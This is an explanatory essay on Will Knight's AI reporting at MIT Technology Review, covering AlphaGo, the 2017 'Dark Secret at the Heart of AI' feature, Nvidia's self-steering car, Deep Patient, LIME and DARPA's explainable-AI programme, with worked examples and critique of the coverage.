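# Will Knight's AI Reporting at MIT Technology Review, 2014 to 2019

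## Knight's post, the deep learning boom and AlphaGo

Will Knight, a journalist who covers artificial intelligence (AI), wrote for MIT Technology Review from 2008 until 2019, when he left for Wired. Over those years deep learning, a way of training computers on examples, went from a minor specialty to the dominant method in the field. Knight reported on the results, including game-playing programs, self-driving cars, biased algorithms, military AI and faked video. In April 2017 he published "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI", a feature on how little even engineers could explain about what their systems did.

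In *Tales from the Hype Beat* (2023), a Carnegie Council interview, Knight recalled joining the British weekly New Scientist out of college during one of the "AI winters", periods when interest and funding in the field decline. The AI textbook he bought at the time had one small chapter on neural networks. He was New Scientist's online editor, according to *Will Knight*, a short profile on Chineasy, a site for learners of Chinese. He moved to MIT Technology Review in 2008 and became its senior editor for artificial intelligence. The magazine's staff page, also titled *Will Knight*, lists machine learning, automated driving and robotics as part of his beat. He was a senior editor by about 2017, judging by the Chineasy profile, which gives him that title and mentions the feature on inscrutable AI as recent work.

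Knight also covered China. He first went there in 2015 to write about the country's growing skill in robotics, and resolved to learn some of the language before going back. *Will Knight*, a biography from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, names China's AI boom and fundamental research as his subjects at the magazine. He was still writing about China in July 2019, when he covered a self-riding bicycle as a sign of the country's progress in AI chips.

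The magazine was founded in 1899 and is wholly owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the note in The Washington Times' *MIT Technology Review*. MIT Technology Review's *Our mission* gives its purpose as explaining new technologies and their commercial, social and political effects. The articles are written more for curious readers than for specialists. One on the board game Go, for instance, starts by explaining what the stones are for.

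### How a neural network learns

For decades, most AI programs ran on rules and facts that people had typed in. Machine learning programs instead work out the rules from data. This approach had been outside the mainstream since the 1960s but began to gain ground in the 2000s, according to the Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2*.

A neural network is one kind of program that can do this. It consists of many simple connected units, and each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a small adjustment such as turning negative totals into zero. For example, a unit that receives the signals 2 and 1 over connections with weights 0.5 and −0.3 puts out 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.7. If the right answer was 1, the output is too low, and calculus shows which way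 to change each weight and how far relative to the others. The signal of 2 is twice as strong as the other, so its weight changes twice as much. If that weight rises from 0.5 to 0.55, the other rises from −0.3 to −0.275, and the output becomes 0.825, which is closer to 1.

Training repeats that step over millions of examples, adjusting millions of weights at once. No single adjustment means much. As a result, a network "gets good for reasons no one really understands", as the computer scientist Michael Nielsen wrote in his Quanta Magazine column *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* Such a system is called a black box because anyone can see its inputs and outputs but nobody can follow how it gets from one to the other. Knight took up that problem in 2017.

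Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, each of which processes the output of the layer before. In a network trained on photographs, early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to parts of objects and then whole objects, although no one programs this division.

Unlike the examples so far, reinforcement learning doesn't rely on being given the right answers. The program tries things and receives a reward when the result is good, and training makes the rewarded choices more likely. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, used this method to train a network on 49 old Atari video games. By Nielsen's account, the network played hopelessly at first but occasionally did something clever by accident, which training reinforced. It eventually played many of the games better than human experts.

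Deep learning took off after 2012, though much of the mathematics was decades old, because networks need many labelled examples and a great deal of computing power, and both had become available. The internet supplied the examples, and graphics chips, originally designed for video games, supplied the power. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network in ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. With five guesses allowed per photograph, their network missed 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The gap was convincing, and the large technology companies soon began hiring people who could build such networks.

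### AlphaGo

*AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), a post published on Google's research blog on January 27, 2016, presented a DeepMind program that had beaten a professional at Go. MIT Technology Review reported the news in *Google's AI Masters the Game of Go a Decade Earlier Than Expected*. Knight probably wrote the article, since the subject was on his beat, but the archived copy has no byline.

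The article gave general readers two reasons why a board game was news. A Go player has far more moves to choose from than a chess player, and no simple count of material shows who is ahead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the Nature paper behind the announcement, gives figures of roughly 250 legal moves per turn over 150 turns for Go, against 35 moves and 80 turns for chess. These work out to about 10^360 possible sequences for Go and 10^123 for chess.

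No computer can search through either number. Chess programs instead looked a limited number of moves ahead and estimated which player had the better position. Nielsen recounts that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, made that estimate using a formula with more than 8,000 factors. Nobody had managed to write such a formula for Go. Strong players would say that a position had "good shape" and often could not say much more.

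DeepMind's researchers trained networks to supply the judgement that nobody could write down. They began with a *policy network*, which takes in a board position and gives every legal move a probability. They trained its 13 layers on 30 million positions from an online Go server, using the move the human had played as the right answer. On positions kept out of training, it picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group.

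The network had learned to predict human moves rather than to win, so the next stage of training used reinforcement learning. A copy of the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Each game was scored +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and training made the moves in won games more probable and the moves in lost games less so. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

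Silver and colleagues then trained the *value network*, which outputs the expected result from a given position as a single number between −1 and +1. When they trained it on human games, it could memorise them, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same final result. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They fixed this by generating 30 million new positions, each from a separate game that the improved policy network played against itself. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network evaluated new positions about as well as familiar ones.

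During a real game, AlphaGo combines the networks through tree search, which simulates the branching ways the game could continue. At each step from the current position, the search picks the move with the highest sum of its average score so far and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with P = 0.4 starts with a bonus proportional to 0.4, which falls to 0.1 after the move has been tried three times. The search therefore starts with moves a good human would consider and gradually shifts towards those that have scored well.

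At the edge of the tree AlphaGo has to score the position it has reached. The value network gives its estimate, v. A much smaller and faster policy also plays the game out to the end for both sides, and the result, z, is +1 or −1. (This fast policy matches the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it needs 2 microseconds per move where the full network needs 3 milliseconds.) The score V is a weighted mix:

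V = (1 − λ)v + λz

The weight λ sets how much the simulated game counts. AlphaGo played best with λ = 0.5, an even split. That version won at least 95% of its games against versions that combined the parts differently.

If the value network gives a position 0.6, which amounts to an 80% chance of winning, but the simulated game ends in a loss, the position scores V = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2. AlphaGo limits the effect of one bad playout by averaging the scores from all the simulations that pass through a move. If the next simulation reaches a position with v = 0.4 and the playout is a win, that position scores 0.7 and the move's average rises to 0.25. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

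Somewhat surprisingly, the network trained only on human games worked better for suggesting moves inside the search than the stronger network that had gone on to self-play. Silver and colleagues guess that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning focuses on a single best one.

On one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 a larger version, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Fan was a 2-dan professional on a scale that goes up to 9, so the result did not show how the program would do against the best players. In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a 9-dan player with 18 world titles, in Seoul. It won the first three games. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Lee won the fourth after he found a brilliant move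 78 and AlphaGo blundered in reply. AlphaGo won the fifth game (IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player*), for a final score of 4–1.

### How the January article holds up

The magazine's explanation of AlphaGo is correct when checked against the Nature paper. The article describes one network that learned to predict the next move, another that learned to predict the outcome, and a more conventional algorithm that used both to look ahead. A reader with no background could repeat this to someone else. The article reduces the playouts to a passing mention of simulation, which seems reasonable for its length.

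The article is less reliable on how surprised people were. According to the headline, the result came a decade early, but according to the text, most players and programmers had expected to wait "several decades". The headline was more accurate. The paper's phrase is "at least a decade", and the Go programmer Anders Kierulf (Kierulf (2016), in *Google's AlphaGo Beats Professional Go Player*) had expected to wait at least five years and more likely ten.

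A more serious lapse concerns Ilya Sutskever, by then at the new nonprofit OpenAI. The article introduced a round of praise from "other researchers in the field" and quoted Sutskever first, calling the work "a monumental contribution to AI". But Sutskever is one of the paper's authors, and its list of contributions credits him with helping to design and train the networks. Readers should have been told. He also told the magazine that AlphaGo had essentially taught itself to win, which is true of the self-play but passes over the 30 million human positions it started from. (In 2017 DeepMind did build a version, AlphaGo Zero, that learned with no human games at all.)

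Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who ran an AI startup, gave the magazine its most useful outside comment. He pointed out that AlphaGo was not an example of end-to-end learning, in which one network goes straight from raw input to final action, because people had divided the problem into parts and engineered how the parts fitted together. This was a good corrective to the article's opening claim that Google was moving towards AI with "more humanlike intuition".

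### What carried over from Go

Nielsen thought much of the press was making too much of how hard Go was and how early the win had come. He cared about whether AlphaGo's methods would be useful for anything else, which Deep Blue's mostly had not been. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, told the magazine that AlphaGo's methods would be useful elsewhere because they were general-purpose. He named medical diagnosis and climate modelling as possible uses, and said better personal assistants would likely come first at Google.

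The optimists were soon proved right about games. Sutskever had predicted that the same technique would work for many others, and by the end of 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero had mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. Assistants took longer and began with a different method. ChatGPT and its rivals grew out of networks that predict the next word of a text, though developers also used reinforcement learning, as AlphaZero had, to steer them with people's ratings of their answers.

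Nielsen also wondered whether networks might soon capture some of the intuition that goes into writing mathematical proofs, and they since have. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Marcus's remark about AlphaGo also holds here, since a trained network did much of the work of finding the proof and a conventional program checked it.

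After the Seoul match, DeepMind cautioned in a post, reprinted by History of Information, that it was "still a long way" from a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. That was plainly true of AlphaGo, which could only play Go. The claim would be much harder to defend about the models of 2026, which write software and prove theorems.

Nielsen had his own reasons for caution in 2016. One was that networks can misclassify adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues had created such images by making slight changes to pictures that an extremely good image-recognition network had classified correctly. Another reason was that networks needed many examples to learn. AlphaGo had learned from 150,000 human games, while a person can learn a great deal from far fewer.

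## "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI" and the two systems it opens with

On April 11, 2017, about a year after the Seoul match, MIT Technology Review published Knight's *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*. His focus had shifted from what deep learning could do to how little anyone could explain about it. He argued that deep learning should not transform fields such as medicine and finance until its creators understood it better and its users could hold it to account.

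The article opens on the roads of Monmouth County, New Jersey, with an experimental car from the chip maker Nvidia that had learned to drive by watching a person. Knight asks what would happen if the car hit a tree or sat at a green light. Its engineers might struggle to find the reason, and the car had no way to explain its actions.

Knight then turns to the mathematical models that already helped determine who got parole, a loan or a job. He writes that anyone with access to those models could understand how they reached their results, but that banks, employers and the military were now looking at methods that might be impossible to understand. Tommi Jaakkola, a machine learning professor at MIT, tells him that for an investment, medical or military decision "you don't want to just rely on a 'black box' method".

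Knight mentions European Union rules that might oblige companies to explain automated decisions, then suggests that using AI could soon require "a leap of faith". His second example is Deep Patient, a program at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that predicted diseases from patients' records. Joel Dudley, who led the team, says, "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work."

After opening with the two systems, the article covers the history, from programs whose rules anyone could read in the code to deep learning. The rest discusses attempts to show what a network is doing and whether a complete explanation is possible.

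A year later, the article opened *AI and bias* (2018), a Japanese collection from MIT Technology Review. Its headline there translates roughly as "The option left to humanity: not trusting AI, not using it", which is blunter than Knight's own view that understanding should come first.

### Why reading the numbers doesn't help

Engineers can open the file that holds a network's weights, they know how training set them, and with enough patience they could redo by hand the arithmetic that turned a camera image into a steering command. But they usually lack a short explanation of why that image led to that command. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable* made the same distinction in August 2016, saying that people can know everything about what a network is doing and still discern very little about how or why.

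A very small network can show the gap. Suppose patients should always take drugs A and B together, and a network should output 1, an alarm, for anyone who takes only one. Each input is 1 if the patient takes that drug and 0 if not. Unit 1 adds the two inputs. Unit 2 adds them, subtracts 1, and changes any negative total to 0. The output is unit 1's signal minus twice unit 2's.

| Patient takes | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
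|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both drugs | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network is right every time and all its numbers are visible, but no single number represents "one drug without the other". The weights on drug A don't show whether taking A makes an alarm more likely, because that depends on whether the patient also takes drug B. Adding A sets off the alarm for a patient who takes neither drug, but stops it for a patient who already takes B.

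A second network gives the same four answers with different weights. Unit 1 computes A − B, unit 2 computes B − A, both turn negative totals into zero, and the output is the sum of the two results. The weight from drug A to unit 2 was +1 in the first network and is −1 in this one, so a weight has meaning only in combination with the others.

Here a person can recover the rule by trying all four kinds of patient. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there would be more than a million kinds, and even a small camera image allows more combinations than anyone could try. The number of weights grows too, and the Toronto network that won ImageNet in 2012 had about 60 million.

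Large networks probably also use the same units to represent several features, which researchers call superposition. In superposition, a feature such as "wheel" or "fur" corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Red Hat's *How Neural Networks Might Actually Think* (2025) compares features to chords rather than single notes. Units can be combined in far more ways than there are units, so a network can represent more features than it has units. As a result, someone who studies a single unit finds parts of many features but no complete one.

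Knight's claim has held up well. In 2025 TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that engineers still didn't really know how their models worked. Researchers can now locate some facts inside language models by copying the activity of certain components from one run into another. But according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), even when strong evidence places a concept in one part of a model, changing a different part can sometimes alter the model's information about it. Knight went too far only when he wrote that computers had programmed themselves "in ways we cannot understand". "Do not yet" would have been safer than "cannot", since researchers have been working out parts of how these systems work ever since.

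### Nvidia's car

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) had described Nvidia's car a year before Knight's article. The car's network turned images from one front-facing camera directly into steering commands, with no separate stages for finding lane markings or planning a path. Marcus had pointed out that AlphaGo did not use this kind of end-to-end learning.

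To collect examples, people drove for about 72 hours, mostly in central New Jersey, in sun, rain, fog and snow. Cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while a computer logged the steering. The researchers expressed each steering command as 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres. A right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02, the same bend to the left gives −0.02, and a straight road gives 0. (The radius itself would be infinite on a straight road, which is no use as a training target.)

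Good drivers seldom drift out of position, so their driving contains few examples of how to recover. A network trained only on their driving could make small errors that added up until the car left the road. The researchers therefore mounted one camera to the left and one to the right, whose pictures resemble the view from a car that has drifted. They made more such pictures by shifting and rotating the images in software. They paired each of these pictures with a steering command calculated to bring the car back into position within two seconds.

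The network had nine layers and 27 million connections, but only about 250,000 adjustable weights because most of the layers were convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, here 5 × 5 or 3 × 3, at many positions across the image.

Bojarski and colleagues first tested the network in a simulator, on recordings of about 100 miles of driving in Monmouth County. The simulator altered each frame to show what the camera would have filmed if the network had been steering. Whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the centre of its lane, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The researchers assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, which gives their measure of autonomy:

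autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) / elapsed time in seconds) × 100

Ten interventions in 600 seconds come to 60 seconds of human driving, so autonomy is (1 − 60/600) × 100 = 90%.

The researchers measured the share of time the car steered itself on real roads. It was about 98% on a typical drive from Nvidia's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The car also drove 10 miles of the Garden State Parkway without any intervention. At six seconds per intervention, a 98% score would still allow 12 interventions an hour, or one every five minutes.

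Knight wrote that the network delivered the commands for "the steering wheel, the brakes, and other systems", which looks like a mistake. The network in the paper has a single output, the steering command 1/r, as does the one in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), an Nvidia paper from the same month as Knight's article. Such a network did not control the pedals, so it could steer a car into a tree but could not leave one sitting at a green light.

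Two other phrases are too strong. Knight called the network "huge", but it had less than a hundredth as many weights as the 2012 ImageNet winner. He also wrote that the car followed no instruction from an engineer. Nobody wrote rules for driving, but engineers did calculate the correct steering for the off-centre images and remove lane changes and turns from the training data.

Knight was right on the point that mattered most to the article. Bojarski and colleagues published pictures of the activity in the network's first two convolutional layers. For an unpaved road, the pictures clearly show the road's outline, which nobody had told the network to look for. For a forest with no road, they show mostly noise. The pictures are good evidence of what the network detected in an image, but they don't explain why it turned the wheel by a particular amount. The researchers themselves called for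 better ways to see inside the network and to verify that it was robust.

The failure Knight imagined had already happened to the system that inspired Nvidia's. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a much smaller network to steer a vehicle on public roads. According to Scientific American, the vehicle suddenly swerved at a bridge during a drive in 1991. Pomerleau eventually found that the network had been using the grass at the roadside as its guide, and the bridge had no grass. He worked this out by testing how the network responded to different images, not by reading its weights.

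### Deep Patient

In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) tried to predict patients' new diagnoses in 2014 using hospital records that ended in 2013. They used the records of about 700,000 patients to learn a compact way of describing a patient, another 200,000 to learn which descriptions went with which diseases, and another 76,214 to test the predictions.

Each patient's record was first converted into a list of 41,072 numbers. Most were counts of how often a diagnosis, drug, procedure or laboratory test appeared in the record, and 300 of them summarised the topics of the doctors' notes. About 99% of the entries were zero, since no one has most diseases or takes most drugs.

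The researchers compressed these lists with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer:

y = s(Wx + b)

z = s(Wᵀy + b′)

Here x is the patient's list, W is a table of weights, b and b′ are further adjustable numbers, and s squashes each result into the range from 0 to 1. The first line turns 41,072 numbers into 500, called y. The second uses the same weights in the other direction (Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped) to produce z, a reconstruction of the full list. Training changes the weights to bring z as close as possible to x. Because y has only 500 numbers, the network has to use regularities in the data. If patients who take insulin nearly always have a diagnosis of diabetes, for instance, one number can represent both facts.

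During training, the researchers also set a random part of each list to zero and made the network restore the original values, because real records have gaps. They then stacked three autoencoders. The second learned to encode the first one's 500 numbers as 500 new ones, and the third did the same with the second one's output.

Miotto and colleagues made the predictions for 2014 with a random forest, not with the autoencoders. A random forest is an older method that combines many decision trees, and they used 100 trees for each of 78 diseases. Each tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no tests on the 500 numbers. A doctor could read such a test, for example whether number 212 is above 0.4, but would not know what number 212 stood for.

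For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of forest on the raw lists and on lists compressed by simpler methods. The best of these methods on average was principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique that doesn't use a neural network. The main measure was the AUC, the chance that the program gives a higher score to a random patient who gets the diagnosis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

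| Measure | Raw records | PCA | Deep Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, average over diseases | 0.659 | 0.696 | 0.773 |
| AUC, schizophrenia | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| AUC, liver cancer | 0.830 | 0.867 | 0.886 |
| F-score, average | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.181 |

Dudley told Knight that many methods were "pretty good" at predicting disease from records but that "this was just way better". The first half of the table gives his claim some support, at least against the other methods in the paper. Deep Patient had the highest AUC on every disease except cancers of the brain and nervous system, where PCA was slightly ahead. The margin was smaller on a more practical measure. Among patients who received a new diagnosis within 180 days, the disease that Deep Patient ranked first was correct 41.8% of the time, compared with 36.3% for the best alternative. Miotto and colleagues did not compare the program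 with doctors or with models built for a single disease.

Knight's own phrase, "incredibly good at predicting disease", is harder to defend. The F-score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that the program catches:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the share of alarms that are correct equals the share of cases the program catches, a score of 0.181 means both are about 18%. If the program caught half of the cases, only about 11% of its alarms would be correct. A 2018 review, *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*, instead repeated that Deep Patient had "over 90% accuracy". That figure is correct but means little, because most patients don't develop any given disease in a given year. If one patient in 50 develops a disease, a program that always answers "no" is 98% accurate.

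The program was also weak on some very common conditions. For high blood pressure and for diabetes without complications, every method had an AUC below 0.6. Miotto and colleagues attributed this partly to their laboratory data, which counted how often each test appeared in a record but left out the results. The data showed that a patient had had a blood sugar test, but not that the reading was high. Knight's readers would not have guessed that the results were missing, since he describes the hospital's data as drawn from "test results, doctor visits, and so on".

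The schizophrenia result is the most striking part of Knight's account, because doctors find the disease hard to predict and Dudley could not explain how the program did it. It is less mysterious given that a random forest working from the raw records already reached 0.791, which means much of the signal was there without deep learning. The program was also predicting when a diagnosis would first appear in Mount Sinai's records, which can be long after the illness begins, so some of these patients may already have been taking antipsychotic drugs or seeing a psychiatrist. That is a guess, but someone could have tested it by checking which entries the random forest relied on.

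Knight was right that Deep Patient gave no reasons for its predictions. Miotto and colleagues wrote that its features were "not easily interpretable" and proposed adding a tool to show doctors the basis for each prediction. They also planned to include test results, try the method at other hospitals and study what rules it had found. Miotto and Dudley later worked with Landi, Glicksberg and colleagues on *Deep representation learning of electronic health records to unlock patient stratification* (2020), which uses deep learning to sort patients into groups.

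Both systems are fair examples of engineers being unable to explain what they had built, but weaker examples of opacity holding back a technology that was otherwise ready. Knight gives the difficulty of predicting failures as one reason that Nvidia's car was still experimental. However, the car needed help every few minutes, so it would have been experimental even if it could explain every steering decision. Deep Patient would have needed to make far fewer errors, as well as give reasons, before a doctor could act on its predictions.

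## The case for explainable AI and the answers to it

The two systems in *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* serve a short argument. Knight didn't set it out formally, but it comes to this:

1. Deep learning systems will sometimes fail.
2. When nobody understands how a system decides, it is hard to predict when it will fail.
3. In fields such as medicine, finance and defence, unforeseen failures can do serious harm.
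4. So deep learning should not transform those fields until its creators understand it better and its users can hold it to account.

The third step is implied, and the others are close to his own words. Knight wrote that the change "won't happen—or shouldn't happen" otherwise. "Won't" was a poor forecast, because companies adopted deep learning without waiting to understand it, but "shouldn't" is harder to judge. The argument is weakest between the second step and the conclusion, because engineers can also find failures by testing a system they don't understand.

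Others had written about the problem before Knight. Nautilus had covered it in August 2016, including the coming European rules and a client who chose a less accurate model because people could understand it. That October, Nature published Davide Castelvecchi's *Can we open the black box of AI?*, which began with the story of Dean Pomerleau's swerving vehicle. Knight mainly added the condition that people should understand a system before using it.

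### LIME

One remedy in Knight's article came from Carlos Guestrin's group at the University of Washington. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME alters one input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results, all without looking inside the network. It greys out random sets of patches in a photograph, for example, or deletes words from an email.

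The explanation of an input x is the simple model g that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the network, L measures how badly g imitates f on inputs similar to x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used weighted sums for g and allowed only a fixed number of words or patches, often ten. They defined L as

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered input and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the original remain. The factor πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) gives less weight to inputs at a greater distance D from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.

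The two-drug alarm from the previous section shows how much LIME's explanation depends on σ. That network outputs 1 if a patient takes exactly one of drugs A and B. Suppose LIME is explaining the output of 0 for a patient who takes both. Removing either drug gives 1, and removing both gives 0. If σ is so small that the case with both removed hardly counts, the best fit is g = 2 − A − B. Each drug then counts against an alarm, which is right for this patient, since stopping either one would set it off. If σ is so large that all the cases count equally, the best fit is g = 0.5, which puts no weight on either drug, and a doctor would conclude that neither mattered.

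Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a weighted sum may misrepresent a network whose behaviour is too irregular even close to the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified further sources of uncertainty in how LIME fits its explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether LIME helps people catch one. It learned to tell wolves from huskies from 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky on snow and a wolf without snow, both of which it got wrong. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw LIME's explanations for the same pictures, and answered the questions again.

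| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a big change, but all the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning. There was also no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students might have spotted the snow on a second look anyway.

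Another of the paper's experiments is more relevant to Knight's argument. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94.0% of the time on held-out messages, but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. A version trained on cleaned data was right 88.6% of the time on the messages and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone using the usual accuracy test would have picked the worse classifier, but most people who saw the explanations picked the better one, even without training in machine learning.

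Guestrin told Knight that truly interpretable AI was still a long way off, and that the dream was a system that could explain itself in conversation.

### Nvidia's heat maps and DARPA's programme

Nvidia's engineers wanted to know which parts of the camera image determined how their car steered. In their April 2017 paper, they averaged the activity in each convolutional layer into a single map. They enlarged the map from the deepest layer to the size of the one before it, multiplied the two, and repeated this layer by layer until they reached the original image. Only places that were active in every layer stayed bright. These were usually lane markings, road edges and other cars, and sometimes bushes beside the road, which an engineer might not have thought to include.

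The engineers then confirmed that the steering depended mainly on the bright regions, a check that not everyone who makes such pictures does. Shifting only those regions sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the rest had much less effect.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had a much larger effort under way. Defense One's *New project wants AI to explain itself* (2016) reported that DARPA's explainable AI programme, XAI, would start in May 2017 and run for four years. Knight covered the programme in *The U.S. Military Wants Its Autonomous Machines to Explain Themselves* (2017), four weeks before his feature. David Gunning, who ran it, told him that an opaque model might often be acceptable, but not for an intelligence officer trying to identify a target. Knight also pointed out that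 explanations could prevent errors, for example by revealing that a program recognises cats by texture alone and so might mistake a furry rug for one.

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the aim as systems that people can understand and "appropriately" trust, which includes knowing when not to trust them. According to Gunning's 2017 slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 11 teams built such systems, the research institute IHMC studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. Knight's figure of 13 groups fits if he counted the last two. Some teams changed deep networks to learn features that people could name. Others built more structured models, or experimented on a finished network to infer a readable model of it, much as LIME does. When the Rutgers team's program labeled a face angry,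 it showed similar faces from its training data as the explanation.

In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a 2021 retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reported that people preferred systems that explained themselves, but that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough to need them. Explanations that took too much effort to read could make people do worse. They helped most when the AI was wrong, the case Knight worried about. No single technique worked for every purpose.

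Gunning's slides also list 14 items of press coverage under the heading "XAI In the News". *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* is the earliest.

### People can't explain themselves either

*The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* drew a large response from technical readers, many of whom objected that human thinking is opaque too. A Slashdot discussion titled *A Big Problem With AI* began the day the article came out and attracted 389 comments. One commenter wrote that humans "are not immune to this problem". On an engineers' forum, the first of 51 comments on the article was that nobody knows how Einstein thinks either.

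Knight had anticipated this argument. Jeff Clune, then a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, told him that people's explanations are probably incomplete even when they sound reasonable, and that the same could be true of AI. Clune suggested that some of intelligence might be instinct that nobody can explain.

Yampolskiy (2019) went further in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. In split-brain experiments, patients whose brain halves can no longer communicate normally make up reasons for things they have already done. Yampolskiy argued that explanations of a machine's decisions must give up either accuracy or comprehensibility. Suppose a network uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. An explanation that names the top two leaves out 98 others that may have changed the result, and one that lists all the facts and weights is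 useless to the applicant. He concluded that advanced AI will make some decisions that nobody can explain. But he counts only explanations that are both 100% accurate and comprehensible, a stricter standard than people apply to bank managers.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli defends simplified explanations. We explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, not their neurons, and he thinks an explanation at that level can be enough to justify a machine's decision too. He builds on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Knight had also interviewed. Dennett accepted that people explain themselves badly but didn't think this excused machines. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, paraphrases him as saying that if a network can't explain itself better than we explain ourselves, "then don't trust it".

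Distrusting every system that can't explain itself seems too strict as a general rule, since people trust plenty of things that explain nothing, such as thermometers. Still, there are good reasons to hold a network to a higher standard than a person. A flaw in a network affects patients at every hospital that uses it, which is more people than one doctor's bad habit would affect. People also have much less experience of how networks go wrong than of how other people do.

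The dispute has continued in law, where Cox (2026) questions arguments for human decisions that rest on a right to an explanation, because human judges sometimes don't know what they ought to do. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search for a path through what each side knows, and shows that in this model it can fail even when both sides communicate perfectly and want the same thing. If so, people will have to trust some systems for other reasons, most obviously a good record.

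### Accuracy and the pneumonia model

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) for relying on AI systems with a good record. Medical theories have often been wrong, so he thought verifying a system's accuracy could matter more than explaining it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain.

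A case from the 1990s shows how hard that can be. Researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate was a neural network trained by Rich Caruana, later of Microsoft. Another program learned readable rules from the same records, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real. Fast Forward Labs explains that asthma patients with pneumonia did better than average because they received excellent care. A hospital that sent them home because of the rule would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

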